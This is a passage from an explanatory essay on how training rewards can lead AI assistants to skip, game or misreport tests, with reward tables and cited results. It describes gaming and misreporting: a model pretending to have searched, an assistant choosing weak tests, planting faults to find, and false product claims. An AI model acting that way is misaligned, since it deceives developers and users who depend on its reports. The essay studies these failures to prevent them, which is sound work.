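OpenAI seems to have accidentally rewarded GPT-5.1 for superficial use of a web tool. Jayjader, a commenter on a discussion forum, quotes a passage attributed to OpenAI that describes this training bug. The model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. According to the passage, this made up most of the model's deceptive behaviour once it was in use. The quotation is second-hand and gives no rates, but it describes the failure one would expect from rewarding tool use without checking what the tool was used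 for.

The release example shows how such a reward goes wrong. Suppose the assistant can also run an easy test that catches only one payment defect in five, and that defects never surface before the rating. The table compares two bonuses, using invented amounts.

| What the assistant does | No bonus | 0.15 for running any test | 0.5 for reporting a confirmed defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the thorough test | 0.780 | 0.930 | 0.930 |
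| Runs the easy test | 0.876 | 1.026 | 0.906 |
| Runs no test | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

If training rewards a model for running any test, the easy test becomes the most attractive, because it earns the bonus and seldom produces bad news. A bonus for confirmed defects favours the thorough test, since it more than offsets the lower rating that bad news receives. The difference matters for current coding agents, which, on at least one benchmark, already check almost every finished solution but miss many faults.

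Rewarding an assistant for finding defects could also backfire. If it both writes and tests the code, it could get more reward by leaving faults to find. Trainers could reduce this risk by planting faults in code that the assistant didn't write and rewarding it only for finding those. They would need to vary the faults and include plenty of sound releases, or the assistant might learn to recognize the planted faults or to raise false alarms.

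### Supplying the facts

If the payment test runs automatically before the assistant answers, the assistant can't choose whether to learn the result, whatever the reward. People also avoid information less when they see it by default.

Giving an assistant a relevant fact doesn't make it use the fact or report it. In the *TruthRL* results, giving the untrained Llama model relevant documents raised its correct answers from 32.1% to 37.7%, but its wrong answers also rose slightly because it admitted uncertainty less often. Qwen2.5-7B benefited much more, and its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 46.5%. The documents helped most when combined with a suitable reward. With the documents, Llama trained on the three-way reward gave 44.4% correct answers and 18.8% wrong ones. Wei and colleagues caution that retrieved documents can themselves be irrelevant or wrong.

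The Marketplace assistant is a clearer warning, because it had the product list and still claimed most of the time that products had features they lacked. Giving unwelcome facts to a model trained on approval may therefore end its ignorance but lead it to conceal them. The simplest protection is to show the developer the test result directly, so she doesn't depend on the assistant to pass it on.

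Automatic checks only cover problems that somebody anticipated. They suit a known payment test better than an open-ended review, where part of the assistant's job is to work out what to look for. They could also falsely reassure a developer who takes passed tests to mean that the assistant has looked for every other problem too.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers also publish guidelines for how their models should behave. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to follow evidence where it leads, to examine convenient conclusions at least as strictly as inconvenient ones, and to be honest about what it did and didn't do. In its *Model Spec*, OpenAI asks its models to be open about their knowledge, confidence and actions, and counts deliberately misleading omissions as dishonest.

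In the release example, Anthropic's guidance would favour running the test, and both companies' guidance would rule out hiding that nobody had run it. But written guidance changes a model only through training, so it may have little effect if graders can't see which checks the model skipped.

Current models don't follow this guidance reliably. Claude Opus 5 came out about six months after the constitution, and most of its incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were still misleading, though it did better than the other models tested. The comparison can't show whether the guidance helped, because the models differ in many other ways. To find out, a developer could train two copies of the same model, one with the guidance on seeking the truth and one without, and count how often each runs a test whose result might disappoint the user.
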